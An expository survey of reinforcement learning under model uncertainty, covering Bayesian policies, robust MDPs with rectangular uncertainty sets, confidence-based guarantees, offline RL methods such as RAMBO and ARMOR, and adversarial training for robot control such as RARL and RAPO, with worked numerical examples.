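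An example shows how much memory matters here. Suppose the agent thinks a picture is a shirt with probability 80 per cent, a coat with 15 per cent and a dress with 5 per cent. If it tries the labels in that order, eliminating each wrong one, it makes 0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.25 wrong guesses on average. If it always answers "shirt", it makes 0.2 × 20 = 4, given the limit of 20 guesses. The best policy without memory chooses labels at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 80, 15 and 5, and averages about 1.3 wrong guesses (ignoring the limit).

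Rahme (2022), in *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms*, argues that a policy's randomness should reflect what the agent is unsure of. For example, an agent may have to make ten left-or-right choices in a row to reach a goal at either the far left or the far right, without knowing which. If it tosses a coin at every choice, it reaches the goal on about one attempt in 1,024. If it tosses a coin once and then keeps to that side, it succeeds on about half its attempts.

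The best policy under a belief can consist of actions that are suboptimal in every candidate environment. Ghosh and colleagues prove this with two equally likely MDPs and three actions. The first action gives a reward of 1 in one MDP and −2 in the other, the second gives the reverse, and the third gives 0 in both. An agent that knew its MDP would never take the third action, but an agent that doesn't know should take it, because each of the other two has an expected reward of −0.5.

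Their proof covers only policies without memory. That restriction matters in this example, because an agent with memory would try the first action once, learn from the reward which MDP it was in, and receive 1 at every later step. With γ = 0.9, its expected discounted return is −0.5 + 9 = 8.5. Memory doesn't always remove the effect, though. Peeking is worse than reading the map correctly in every zoo, but a robot that can't trust its reading should still peek.

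A policy that is almost certainly optimal can also be a poor choice. If an action gives a reward of 1 in 99 per cent of the candidate environments and −200 in the rest, always taking it is optimal with probability 99 per cent, but its average reward is −1.01.

Ghosh and colleagues then tested an approximate method, LEEP, on games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically. LEEP trains four policies, each on a random resample of 200 training levels, and penalises each policy for departing from a combination of all four. On new levels it clearly beat PPO, a standard algorithm, in three of four games and matched it in the fourth. The researchers had chosen games in which earlier work had found a large gap between training and test results. With only 50 training levels of the Maze game, PPO's return on new levels fell during training and ended below that of its initial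 random policy, while LEEP's did not show this decline. The results support taking ignorance into account during training, but they don't test the full Bayesian policy, because LEEP's policies have no memory.

### Training across many simulators

Robotics engineers had already found a rough version of this idea. In domain randomisation, they train a policy in a simulator and vary settings such as friction, mass or surface texture from run to run. The policy learns to do well on average over these settings. If the engineers draw the settings from a distribution that reflects what they know about the real robot, that average is the mean return over a prior.

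OpenAI's 2019 robot hand, which manipulated a Rubik's Cube, is a well-documented example. Its developers trained the policy entirely in simulation while varying the cube's size, the friction and many other settings. A separate program chose which faces to turn, and the policy controlled the fingers that turned them. The best version solved fully scrambled cubes in two of ten attempts on the real hand. The policy also had a memory. When the researchers erased it midway through simulated runs, performance dropped and then recovered, which suggests that the policy used its first moves to learn how the cube behaved. Ghosh and colleagues say their analysis may help explain the successes of policies with memory, and they cite this work as one of them.

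Domain randomisation departs from the Bayesian objective in several ways. Engineers often choose ranges because they work, so the prior becomes something they tune. Settings that are fixed in reality should stay fixed within a run. A simulator that redraws friction at every step trains the policy for the machine worth 1.82, when the real one is worth 2.56. A policy without memory cannot adapt to the setting it is in, so it can only find a compromise among the settings.

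### The cost of planning

The full Bayesian policy is usually impossible to compute, which is the most practical objection to it. With two actions and ten possible next states, looking five steps ahead means considering 20⁵ = 3.2 million sequences, each of which can end in a different belief. When the kernel is fixed, the state must still include the belief, because the ordinary Bellman equation doesn't hold without it. Putting the machine's value of 2.56 into that equation gives 1 + 0.45 × 2.56 ≈ 2.15 instead of 2.56.

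Benyamine and colleagues cite earlier proofs that the problem is NP-hard even with two candidate kernels, each with probability 1/2, so no known method solves every such problem in a time that grows only moderately with its size. The same objective is easy to compute if the kernel is redrawn at each step, which can make it tempting to solve that problem instead of the intended one. However, NP-hardness concerns the most difficult cases, and some cases are easy, such as the stuck switch from the first section, which also has two candidate kernels but can be solved with one press.

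In practice, researchers use approximations. One is to plan with the average kernel, update it after each transition and plan again. This explores too little on its own, as the courier's case suggests, so researchers often add a bonus for actions the agent knows little about. Another remedy is posterior sampling, in which the agent draws one kernel from its belief and acts for a while as if it were true.

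Ma and Lee's algorithm, EUBRL, is a recent version of the bonus approach. Let E be a measure of the agent's ignorance about an action, which shrinks as it tries the action more often, and let u be E divided by its largest possible value. EUBRL plans with the average kernel but replaces the estimated reward r by

$$(1-u)\,r+u\,E.$$

An ordinary bonus adds E to r, so the estimate of r keeps its full weight even when it is unreliable. Here the estimate gets little weight until the agent has evidence for it.

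Ma and Lee prove that, with high probability, the policy falls more than ε short of optimal on only a limited number of steps. For small ε, that number is close to the lowest any algorithm can achieve. The guarantee holds whatever the true MDP is, for a class of priors that includes the standard Dirichlet.

In a small test problem called Loop, EUBRL collected an average of 395 in 1,000 steps, while planning with the average kernel and no bonus collected 233. Much of this gain comes from having any incentive to explore, since RMAX, a 2002 algorithm that assumes the best about anything unfamiliar, collected 394. EUBRL's advantage was larger in bigger problems with rare rewards. All of these problems have states that a computer can list one by one, and Ma and Lee say that extending the method to larger settings is an open problem.

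### When the belief is wrong

An agent with a confidently wrong prior may never try the option that would correct it. Suppose the courier starts with counts of 1 on-time delivery and 99 late ones for the new route. She expects only 1 per cent of deliveries on it to be on time, so she never tries it. If the true rate is 90 per cent, she loses 0.38 per delivery for ever. Ma and Lee prove that their own algorithm can fail in the same way. In their example, an agent with a confidently wrong prior chooses between two options and, with high probability, remains short of optimal for an unlimited number of steps. Starting with small counts reduces the danger, but the agent then spends more time on poor options.

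The prior may also exclude the true kernel. Suppose an agent believes that the gamble's chance of loss is either 2 or 5 per cent, when it is actually 10. As data accumulate, the agent becomes ever more certain of 5 per cent, because that is the closer of the two. It expects 10.4 per gamble and keeps playing, but it receives an average of 8.8 and would do better with the sure 10. A careful designer would notice about 100 losses in 1,000 gambles instead of the 50 expected at 5 per cent. A prior that covers every probability from 0 to 1 would have avoided this error. But even a Dirichlet prior assumes that the probabilities stay fixed, so it offers no protection if they drift or if someone is choosing them.

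Finally, a good average over the belief does not guarantee a good result under the true kernel. The machine with a fixed X is worth 2.56 on average, but it is worth less whenever X is below 0.68, which has a probability of about two thirds under the agent's belief. Similarly, if the courier with the uniform prior is late on her first delivery by the new route, the Bayes-optimal plan for γ = 0.9 is to return to the familiar route and stay there. A new route that works 90 per cent of the time therefore has a one-in-ten chance of being abandoned after a single attempt.

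A Bayesian can reply that this plan is the best one given the courier's beliefs, because most routes that fail the first time are not worth a second try. As with the repeated gambles, this reply is strongest when there are many couriers or machines, provided the prior matches how they vary. An owner of one machine who finds the average too risky can apply a quantile or CVaR to the posterior instead. The only return the machine guarantees for every possible X is 1.

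## The case for guarding against every plausible model

An owner who knows nothing about the machine's durability may reject the uniform belief. If X is uniform, the machine is worth 2.56. But the owner knows just as little about X², the chance of surviving two steps, and if that is uniform instead, the machine is worth 3.46. The owner has no reason to prefer either assumption. The basic appeal of the worst-case objective is that the guaranteed return of 1 is the same under both.

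### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg gave the best-known argument against Savage's view that a sensible agent must act as if it had a single set of probabilities. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws one ball, and four bets pay as follows.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
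| B | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| D | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Ellsberg reported that people often prefer A to B and D to C. No single set of probabilities produces both choices. Preferring A to B implies that the probability of black is below 1/3, while preferring D to C implies that it is above 1/3, since C and D both pay on yellow. The choices also break the sure-thing principle, because the bets in each pair pay the same if the ball is yellow, and otherwise one pays on red and the other on black.

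Ellsberg's evidence was informal, but some of the people he asked kept to their choices after seeing that those choices conflicted with Savage's axioms. Ellsberg wrote that Savage was one of them. This makes it harder for a defender of Savage to dismiss the choices as the kind of mistake people often make with probabilities.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler turned this attitude into a decision rule in 1989. Their agent has a set C of probability distributions and scores each act f by its lowest expected utility over the set:

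$$V(f)=\min_{p\in C}\ \mathbb{E}_p\left[u(f)\right].$$

If the set C contains every possible mix of black and yellow, bets A to D score 33.3, 0, 33.3 and 66.7, which matches the choices Ellsberg described. A narrower set, with between 20 and 40 black balls, gives scores of 33.3, 22.2, 55.6 and 66.7, which also match those choices. An agent can therefore follow this rule without assuming the worst possible urn.

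Gilboa and Schmeidler, like Savage, derived their rule from conditions on an agent's preferences. One new condition is that an agent indifferent between two acts considers letting a coin choose between them at least as good as either act. The agent's preferences determine the set C, as they determine Savage's probabilities, so a designer can't use the theorem to choose the set.

Unlike averaging, the rule can make an agent reverse its preference between two bets after it rules out an outcome on which both pay the same. Suppose the agent chooses bet D over bet C, knowing that both pay the same on yellow, and then learns that the ball isn't yellow. If it updates every distribution in the full set, the lowest probability of black is 0 and the lowest probability of red is 1/3, so it now prefers C. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 that such reversals cannot happen when the set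 has a property they called rectangularity. The same property makes worst-case planning in MDPs practical.

### Statements about every model in a set

Engineers who use formal verification have a different reason to want guarantees that cover the worst case. They try to prove that a system meets a written specification, for example that an aircraft avoids a collision with at least 99 per cent probability. Suilen and colleagues note in their survey that the standard methods assume exact transition probabilities. But the full model is often too large to build, so engineers estimate the probabilities from samples, and a proof about the estimated model may not hold for the real aircraft.

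Averaging over a belief about which model is correct can hide a model that badly fails a limit. Suppose an engineer assigns a probability of 99 per cent to a model with a crash probability of 0.1 per cent, and 1 per cent to a model with a crash probability of 50 per cent. The average crash probability is about 0.6 per cent, which meets a limit of 1 per cent even though the second model far exceeds it. A guarantee that the limit holds for every model in a set allows no such exception, and anyone who accepts the set can rely on the guarantee without sharing the engineer's belief.

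### Rectangular sets and the robust Bellman equation

A robust MDP replaces the single kernel with an uncertainty set 𝒫, and the agent looks for the policy with the best worst-case return:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ R(\pi,P).$$

How hard this is depends on how the probabilities in the set are linked. The set is (s,a)-rectangular if the next-state probabilities for each state-action pair can vary independently of those for every other pair. It is s-rectangular if the probabilities can vary independently from state to state, but those for different actions in the same state may be linked.

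In the hidden-switch example, one number p decides where both buttons lead, so the set is s-rectangular but not (s,a)-rectangular. A designer who ignored this link and gave each button its own unknown probability would allow both buttons to lead to the bad state, and the guaranteed return would fall to 0. If the designer keeps the link and allows any p from 0 to 1, choosing a button by coin toss on every visit guarantees a return of 2.37.

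With an (s,a)-rectangular set, the Bellman equation needs only one change, a minimum inside the maximum:

$$v(s)=\max_{a}\ \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\left[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v(s')\right].$$

With an s-rectangular set, the agent picks a probability for each action, and nature then picks the transitions for all the actions in that state together. Grand-Clément proves that repeating either calculation multiplies the largest error by at most γ each round, as in an ordinary MDP. If the set is also convex (it contains every mixture of its members), some stationary policy is optimal. That policy may need to randomise in the s-rectangular case but never in the (s,a)-rectangular case, where the value is also the same whether nature fixes the kernel or picks afresh at each visit.

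Without rectangularity, the equation can give the wrong value, because the worst probabilities in different states may not belong to the same kernel. Suppose a drone flies to a depot and back in a steady wind that blows along the route in an unknown direction. Each leg succeeds with probability 0.9 with the wind behind the drone and 0.7 against it. One leg is always upwind, so the round trip succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. A rectangular model allows a headwind both ways and gives 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Enlarging a set cannot raise its minimum, so 0.49 is still a valid lower bound, though a loose one.

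Designers accept such looseness because the exact answer can be very hard to compute. Grand-Clément shows that for general sets, finding the worst-case return can be NP-hard even when the policy is fixed. In his proof, adapted from Joel Goh and colleagues, only one state in a network gives a reward. Nature chooses the routes between states, subject to a condition that stops it from keeping the agent away from that state for ever. Its best choice is to send the agent through every other state exactly once before returning, so finding the worst case means deciding whether such a tour exists, which is known to be NP-hard.

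### One backup by hand

A backup evaluates the right-hand side of the Bellman equation once. Suppose an action can lead to states worth 10, 4 or 0, ignoring rewards and discounting. The data give a best estimate and an interval for each transition probability.

| Value of next state | Interval | Estimate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
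| 0 | 0.05 to 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Expected value | | 7.8 | 6.2 |

We find the worst case by starting every probability at its lower limit and giving what remains to the worst states first. The lower limits add up to 0.65, which leaves 0.35. The state worth 0 takes 0.15 of this and reaches its upper limit of 0.2. The state worth 4 takes the other 0.2 and rises to 0.3, so the state worth 10 stays at 0.5. The expected value is 10 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.3 = 6.2. Giving the remainder to the best states first produces the best case, 8.6.

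An agent that trusts the estimate would choose this action over a sure 7, and a robust agent would take the 7.

The shape of the set matters as well as its size. An L₁ set limits the sum of the absolute errors in a distribution instead of giving each probability its own interval. With a limit of 0.2, nature can move only 0.1 of the probability from the state worth 10 to the state worth 0, so the worst-case value is 6.8.

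The figure of 6.2 is still an average over chance. Suppose another action is known to yield 12.6 or 0 with equal probability. Its mean is 6.3, so a robust agent prefers it, even though it yields nothing half the time and the first action yields nothing at most 20 per cent of the time. To guard against bad luck as well, the agent would have to replace the inner expectation with a risk measure.

### From data to a guarantee

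Intervals like these can come from counts. If an outcome occurs in some fraction of N independent tries, Hoeffding's inequality says that with probability at least 1 − δ the true probability lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

of that fraction. To have 95 per cent confidence in all three intervals at once, one can allow each an error probability of 0.05/3. If the observed fractions stay at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the worst case rises towards the estimate of 7.8 as data accumulate.

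| Tries | Margin on each probability | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.155 | 6.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.049 | 7.31 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 7.65 |

A whole MDP has many more probabilities, and the set must contain all the true ones at once. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2025) follows the usual practice of dividing the permitted error, δ, equally among them. For 1,000 state–action pairs with three outcomes each, this multiplies the number of tries needed per pair by only about 2.4, because that number grows with the logarithm of 1/δ. Having to try every pair separately adds more to the total.

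Now let P₀ be the true kernel, and suppose the set contains it with probability at least 95 per cent. The agent computes a robust policy and its worst-case value z. Whenever the set contains P₀, the policy's true return R(π, P₀) can't be lower than z, since z is the minimum over the set. Hence

$$\Pr\left[R(\pi,P_0)\ge z\right]\ \ge\ \Pr\left[P_0\in\mathcal{P}\right]\ \ge\ 0.95.$$

The computed value z is a lower bound on the policy's true value with at least the confidence of the set. The probability can be higher, because the policy may still achieve at least z when the true kernel lies outside the set. The bound also holds if the agent chooses its policy after looking at the data, because z is the minimum over the whole set for whichever policy it picks.

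The 95 per cent means that if many teams each gathered fresh data and built their sets this way, at least 95 per cent of their bounds would hold in the long run. The bounds concern the mean return, so 95 per cent is not the share of runs that go well. The guarantee also assumes that the data came from the kernel the policy will face.

Robustness can change how much data an agent needs. *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Laixi Shi and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that sample a nominal model to learn a near-optimal robust policy for a set of models of a given size around it. With sets based on total variation, which is half the L₁ distance, the agent needs fewer samples than it would to learn an ordinary optimal policy. With sets based on the chi-squared divergence, which measures squared errors relative to the nominal probabilities,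 it can need far more.

### Learning with a policy always ready

In *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, Suilen, Simão and colleagues (2022) built a method that a user can stop at any moment. The agent keeps an interval for each unknown probability. To explore, it assumes the best kernel the intervals allow, which leads it to actions that might turn out well. To produce a policy for the user, it assumes the worst kernel and reports the worst-case value. It then updates the intervals with new data and repeats the cycle.

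They tried Hoeffding intervals and a more flexible kind that they call linearly updating intervals. These start at almost the full range from 0 to 1, and the agent treats this prior as if it rested on 5 to 10 earlier observations. After 70 successes in 100 tries, the new limits are

$$\frac{10\times 0.0001+70}{110}\approx 0.64\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{10\times 0.9999+70}{110}\approx 0.73.$$

If new data contradict an interval, the method gives the prior less weight, so the interval can move or widen again.

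Only the Hoeffding intervals have the confidence guarantee. For the same 70 successes, an exact 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.79, so the flexible interval is too narrow to give that guarantee. The gap grows with more data, because the flexible interval shrinks in proportion to 1/N, while the sampling error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N.

The researchers tested six problems: a 30-state chain, a simplified aircraft encounter, a slippery 10 × 10 grid with traps, a choice among 99 slot machines, and a betting game in a favourable and an unfavourable version. They ran each experiment 100 times, with up to a million trajectories (passes through the problem). The flexible intervals were the first to yield an optimal policy on every problem, though Hoeffding intervals did about as well on the chain and the grid. On the chain, both methods recovered from early mistakes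 within about 100 trajectories, while wider intervals taken from UCRL2, an established reinforcement learning algorithm, needed more than 100,000.

The betting game shows when caution helps. The player starts with 10 coins and makes six even-money bets of up to 10 coins each. In the unfavourable version, each bet wins with probability 0.2, so the best plan is to bet nothing. A robust agent does this from the start because its intervals for the probability of winning include low values. Early results misled an agent that planned with point estimates, and it needed almost 10,000 trajectories to correct itself. In the favourable version, where each bet wins with probability 0.8, a robust agent refuses good bets until its lower bound on the probability of winning rises above one half.

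Values computed from point estimates also tended to be higher than the policy's true value, while those computed from intervals were usually lower. For the flexible intervals, this underestimation was observed on six small problems but has not been proved.

In a further test, the researchers swapped the transition probabilities partway through learning, after between 100 and 100,000 trajectories. Only the flexible intervals, with a cap on the weight of old data, found the optimal policy both before and after the change. The researchers left out Hoeffding intervals, whose guarantee no longer holds once the transition probabilities change.

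### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent can't gather more data and has only a fixed record of past behaviour, such as a hospital's treatment histories. If it fits a model to the record and plans with that model, the plan tends to lead into situations where the record has little data and the model happens to be too optimistic.

RAMBO, which Marc Rigter, Bruno Lacerda and Nick Hawes published in 2022, was an influential attempt to apply the worst-case approach here. It represents the model with neural networks and alternates between two training steps. The first updates the policy to raise its return in the model, and the second updates the model to lower that return, with a penalty for poor predictions of the recorded transitions. The penalty limits how far the model can change where data are plentiful, but the model becomes pessimistic where they are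 scarce, so the policy learns to stay near the recorded data. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes proved a guarantee for an idealised version and reported that the practical one outperformed the leading methods of the time on standard benchmarks. In the practical version, however, the designer sets the weight on the adversarial term, and that weight doesn't correspond to any stated confidence level.

Later work changed what the adversary minimises. ARMOR, which Mohak Bhardwaj and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a policy's worst-case improvement over a reference policy, such as the one already in use. Suppose the current policy earns 5 under one plausible model and 9 under another, and a new policy earns 6 and 7. The new policy has the better ordinary worst case, 6 against 5, but switching would lose 2 if the second model is right. ARMOR scores the new policy at −2 and the current one at 0, so the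 agent keeps the current one. Because the reference policy always scores 0, the chosen policy can't do worse than it under any model in the set. Also in 2023, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes followed RAMBO with a method that applies a risk measure across several learned models.

### Too much caution

*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) makes the usual complaint that robust policies can be too cautious. A drone's flight doesn't affect the wind, so planning as if the wind always did the most harm can waste much of what the drone could achieve. The paper also points out the less obvious problem that several policies may tie for the best worst-case performance but differ widely in other cases.

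In their example, an agent is in a state with no reward and tries to reach one with a reward of 1 per step. One action gets it there with probability ξ and the other with probability 2ξ, where ξ is between 0 and 0.5. In the worst case, ξ is 0 and the agent never leaves, whatever it does. Every policy is therefore robustly optimal, including the one that always takes the slower action. With γ = 0.9 and ξ = 0.25, always taking the slower action yields 2.90, while always taking the faster one yields 4.50.

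Abate and colleagues call a policy best-effort if no other policy does at least as well under every kernel in the set and better under at least one. They prove that when the set is s-rectangular, at least one robustly optimal policy is best-effort. Their algorithm finds one by solving the robust problem and then keeping the robustly optimal policies with the highest best-case return. If several remain, it compares how fast their returns improve as the kernel moves away from the worst case.

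They tested this on slippery grids in which each move came in two versions with the same worst-case chance of slipping, but one might slip less often. PRISM, a widely used verification tool, tended to keep whichever version came first in the input. When the worse version came first, PRISM's policy used the better one in only 22 per cent of the states of a 100-state grid. The extra step raised that to 100 per cent and increased the running time from 2.0 to 3.9 seconds. With 10,000 states, the time rose from 48.9 to 54.4 seconds.

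This does not worsen the worst case, but it only breaks exact ties. If the slower action's worst case were just 0.001 better, that action would still be chosen. Abate and colleagues leave near-ties to future work.

Another reply is that much of the caution comes from crude sets, which designers can often improve. Schnitzer and colleagues do this for factored MDPs, in which a state consists of several components. In one standard example, an administrator maintains a network of computers, each of which either works or has failed. Twenty computers give over a million states, but the chance that one fails depends only on its own condition and that of its neighbours. An agent can therefore learn one small set for each component, using data from many different states.

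Combining the components must then not add impossible kernels. Suppose one event has a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and an independent event has a probability between 0.1 and 0.3. Multiplying the limits gives separate intervals for the four joint outcomes. These intervals allow both events to happen with probability 0.18 while only the first happens with probability 0.14. But both events can happen with probability 0.18 only if their individual probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3, in which case only the first happens with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. Schnitzer and colleagues add linear constraints, known as McCormick envelopes, that rule out many such cases.

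On seven test problems, multiplying the limits gave worst-case values that differed from the exact ones by 8 to 36 per cent, while McCormick envelopes matched the exact values to the precision reported. In an aircraft problem with 11,153 states, the envelopes raised the guaranteed value from 0.65 to 0.73. They took 44 seconds to compute, compared with 6 seconds for multiplication and 42 minutes for the exact method.

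The saving in data was larger. At 99.99 per cent confidence, an agent that ignored the structure needed a million trajectories to reach a certain guarantee in the aircraft problem. With factored sets and McCormick envelopes, it reached the same guarantee after 60,000. This relies on knowing which components affect each other. If the designer wrongly assumes that two components are independent, the true kernel may lie outside the set, and the guarantee no longer applies. (Bayesian methods can also produce smaller sets, at the price of a prior.)

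### Who chooses the radius?

The confidence guarantee requires the size of the set to come from the data. In applications, the set often contains all kernels within some radius of an estimate, and designers frequently choose that radius by hand. Schnitzer and colleagues derive the sets from samples in their learning experiments, but allow each probability to vary by a preset 0.025 in their tests of solution speed.

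A preset radius is fine for a speed test but has no statistical meaning. Suppose the true probability of some outcome is 0.5. After 100 tries, the observed fraction has about a 62 per cent chance of being off by more than 0.025, so a set of that radius will probably exclude the true probability. After 10,000 tries, an error that large almost never occurs, and the same radius is larger than necessary. If the designer adjusts the radius until the policy performs well in trials, the trials may be good evidence for the policy, but the worst-case value still has no confidence level.

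A hand-chosen radius can be reasonable when sampling error isn't the main concern. Millions of samples from a simulator reveal its own probabilities almost exactly, but they don't show how far those probabilities are from reality. An engineer may then require a robot to work for any friction coefficient between 0.4 and 0.6, much as a bridge must carry a specified load. The worst-case value is correct for that range, but separate evidence is needed to show that the real floor falls within it.

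The designer can also report how the decision changes with the radius. In the backup with next states worth 10, 4 and 0, letting each estimated probability vary by up to ε gives a worst case of 7.8 − 10ε for small ε. The worst case falls below the sure 7 once ε exceeds 0.08, so the designer only has to judge whether an error of that size is plausible.

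## The case for treating the environment as an opponent

A designer who plans for floor friction anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6 can still rely on that range after choosing the robot's policy, because the floor doesn't react to the robot. A real opponent reacts to the policy, so records of its past choices show only how it responded to an earlier one.

### Two routes

A traveller picks one of two routes on each run. Route 1 gives a reward of 10 and route 2 a reward of 6, but an opponent blocks one of them beforehand, and a blocked route gives 0. So far the opponent has blocked route 2 on 70 per cent of runs and route 1 on the other 30. If those frequencies continue, the average reward is 0.7 × 10 = 7 for route 1 and 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 for route 2, so a traveller who maximises the average reward always takes route 1. Once the opponent notices, it blocks route 1 every time and the traveller gets nothing.

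Always taking route 2 has the same weakness, so the traveller has to randomise. Let x be the probability of taking route 1. The traveller earns 6(1 − x) on average if the opponent blocks route 1, and 10x if it blocks route 2. The smaller of these is the guarantee, and it is largest when they are equal:

$$6(1-x)=10x,\qquad x=0.375,\qquad 10x=3.75.$$

The traveller takes the better route less often because the opponent has more reason to block it. The opponent's matching policy is to block route 1 with probability 0.625. Either route then yields 3.75 on average, so the traveller cannot expect more, and 3.75 is the value of the game. The two policies form an equilibrium, meaning neither side can gain by changing its policy alone.

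The traveller can even publish x, as long as nobody can predict the individual draws. Grand-Clément remarks that randomised policies can be hard to justify in practice, for instance to doctors who would have to leave part of a treatment decision to a random number generator. But against an opponent, the randomness provides the protection, so in 2007 the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program that randomises their road checkpoints and dog patrols.

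The exploitability of a policy is the amount by which its guaranteed return falls short of the value of the game.

| Chance of taking route 1 | Average if the opponent keeps its old habit | Guaranteed average | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.00 | 0 | 3.75 |
| 70% | 5.44 | 1.80 | 1.95 |
| 50% | 4.40 | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| 37.5% | 3.75 | 3.75 | 0 |

For as long as the opponent keeps its old habit, the fully protective safe mixture earns 3.25 less per run than always taking route 1. Always taking route 1 earns more in total if the opponent takes longer than 54 per cent of the runs to adapt. Starting with route 1 and switching to the safe mixture after three blocks in a row does not guarantee the benefits of both. An opponent who knows this rule can block route 1 twice, leave it open once and repeat, which limits the traveller to an average of 3.33 per run.

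### Shapley's stochastic games

In the route game, one run has no effect on the next, whereas in a stochastic game both players' actions also influence the next state. Shapley studied the zero-sum case, in which whatever one side gains, the other loses. If the agent chooses action a with probability x(a) and the opponent chooses o, the value of each state satisfies

$$v(s)=\max_{x}\ \min_{o}\ \sum_a x(a)\left[r(s,a,o)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s,a,o,s')\,v(s')\right].$$

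Shapley proved that these equations have exactly one solution and that each side has an optimal stationary policy, which may need to randomise. A computer can find the solution by repeated substitution, as in an MDP, but it must solve a small game like the route game in every state on every round. A theorem that John von Neumann proved in 1928 implies that the value is the same whichever side announces its probabilities first. The equations also have the same form as those for s-rectangular uncertainty sets, with the opponent's actions in place of nature's kernels.

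To see how the future affects the mixture, suppose the opponent seizes the traveller's vehicle on a blocked route, which ends the game. With γ = 0.9, an open route 1 is now worth 10 + 0.9v and an open route 2 is worth 6 + 0.9v. Making the traveller's two averages equal, as before, gives

$$v=\frac{(10+0.9v)(6+0.9v)}{16+1.8v}\approx 7.02,\qquad x\approx 0.43.$$

Keeping the vehicle is worth the same on both routes, so the difference in pay matters less and the mixture moves closer to even. A traveller who kept the old probability of 0.375 could guarantee only 5.66.

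### An invented opponent

The same mathematics can be useful when no opponent exists. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) wanted policies trained in a simulator to work even when masses and friction differed from the simulator's. Borrowing from H-infinity control, they treated these differences as extra forces. Unexpectedly high friction, for example, acts like a force on a robot's foot against the direction of motion. They trained a second policy, the adversary, to apply the forces that most hurt the first policy's performance.

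Both policies start out random. At every step, both receive the state and choose an action, and the adversary's reward is the negative of the robot's. Training first improves the robot's policy for several rounds with a standard algorithm, TRPO, while the adversary stays fixed. It then improves the adversary while the robot's policy stays fixed, and the two phases alternate. The designer sets a limit on the adversary's force. With a limit of zero, the method reduces to ordinary training.

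Pinto and colleagues tested this on five simulated bodies, with an adversary that pushed on parts such as the foot of a one-legged hopper or both feet of a two-legged walker. They trained 50 policies per task with RARL and 50 with TRPO alone. Without any disturbance, the best RARL policy scored 5,854 on the walker, compared with 5,418 for TRPO. On a running robot called HalfCheetah, the scores were 5,444 for RARL and 5,093 for TRPO. The two methods scored about the same on the other three tasks. When they froze the policies and trained new adversaries against them, the RARL policies performed better.

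RARL policies also performed better under most changes in mass and friction. Training never varied either quantity, so this result supports treating model errors as forces. However, the tests covered a limited range of simulated masses and frictions, and a force limit doesn't correspond to any stated set of kernels or level of confidence.

### Why adversarial training is unstable

Alternating training can cycle. In the route game, the traveller takes route 1, the opponent blocks it, the traveller moves to route 2, the opponent blocks that, and the traveller goes back to route 1. Neither side settles on the equilibrium mixture. One remedy is fictitious play, in which each side responds to the other's average behaviour so far. In a finite two-player zero-sum game, these averages approach an equilibrium.

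Training can also fail because the adversary is too strong. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and an adversary that always wins leaves the robot with no successes to learn from. *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes this problem in a vehicle controller. Several versions of RARL did badly on both safety and efficiency, as did a version of fictitious play with zero-sum rewards. Fictitious play did best when the adversary was also rewarded for cooperating.

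In *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022) likewise gave up the zero-sum assumption. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits first and the other responds, and their algorithm accounts for the adversary's likely response when it updates the agent. The algorithm produces adversaries that are challenging but beatable. Huang and colleagues report more stable training and better robustness in robot control and in merging on to a motorway.

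A more recent method replaces part of the search for a worst case with a formula. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, point out that a trained adversary can miss the worst dynamics altogether. Their uncertainty set contains every next-state distribution p within a distance ε of the simulator's distribution p̂, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If V is the value of the next state, then

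$$\min_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{p}[V]=\max_{\eta>0}\left\{-\frac1\eta\log\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\left[e^{-\eta V}\right]-\frac{\varepsilon}{\eta}\right\}.$$

The term with the logarithm is the entropic risk measure, with η in place of θ. The search over all the distributions in the set is now a search over one number, which a small neural network learns to predict.

The RAPO method also trains on a collection of simulators with different physical settings and gives more weight to the ones where the policy does badly. If all the simulators start with equal weights, each gets a new weight proportional to e^(−βh), where h is the policy's score in that simulator. With β = 0.1, simulators with scores of 10, 8 and 2 get about 22, 27 and 50 per cent of the weight.

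Kim and Sreenath trained a simulated walker with physical settings within 20 per cent of their normal values. They then varied its mass, inertia, friction and motor torque one at a time, from half to one and a half times normal. RAPO matched PPO inside the training range and kept its returns high outside it, where PPO's returns collapsed and RARL was unstable.

In a harder test, a quadrotor had to move a load hanging from a cable along a set path. The load was twice as heavy and the cable twice as long as any in training, and the random disturbances could be twice as strong.

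| Method | Error in familiar conditions (cm) | Error in new conditions (cm) | Crashes in new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 7.5 | 18.2 | 40% |
| RARL | 8.4 | 15.2 | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 | 9.4 | 0% |

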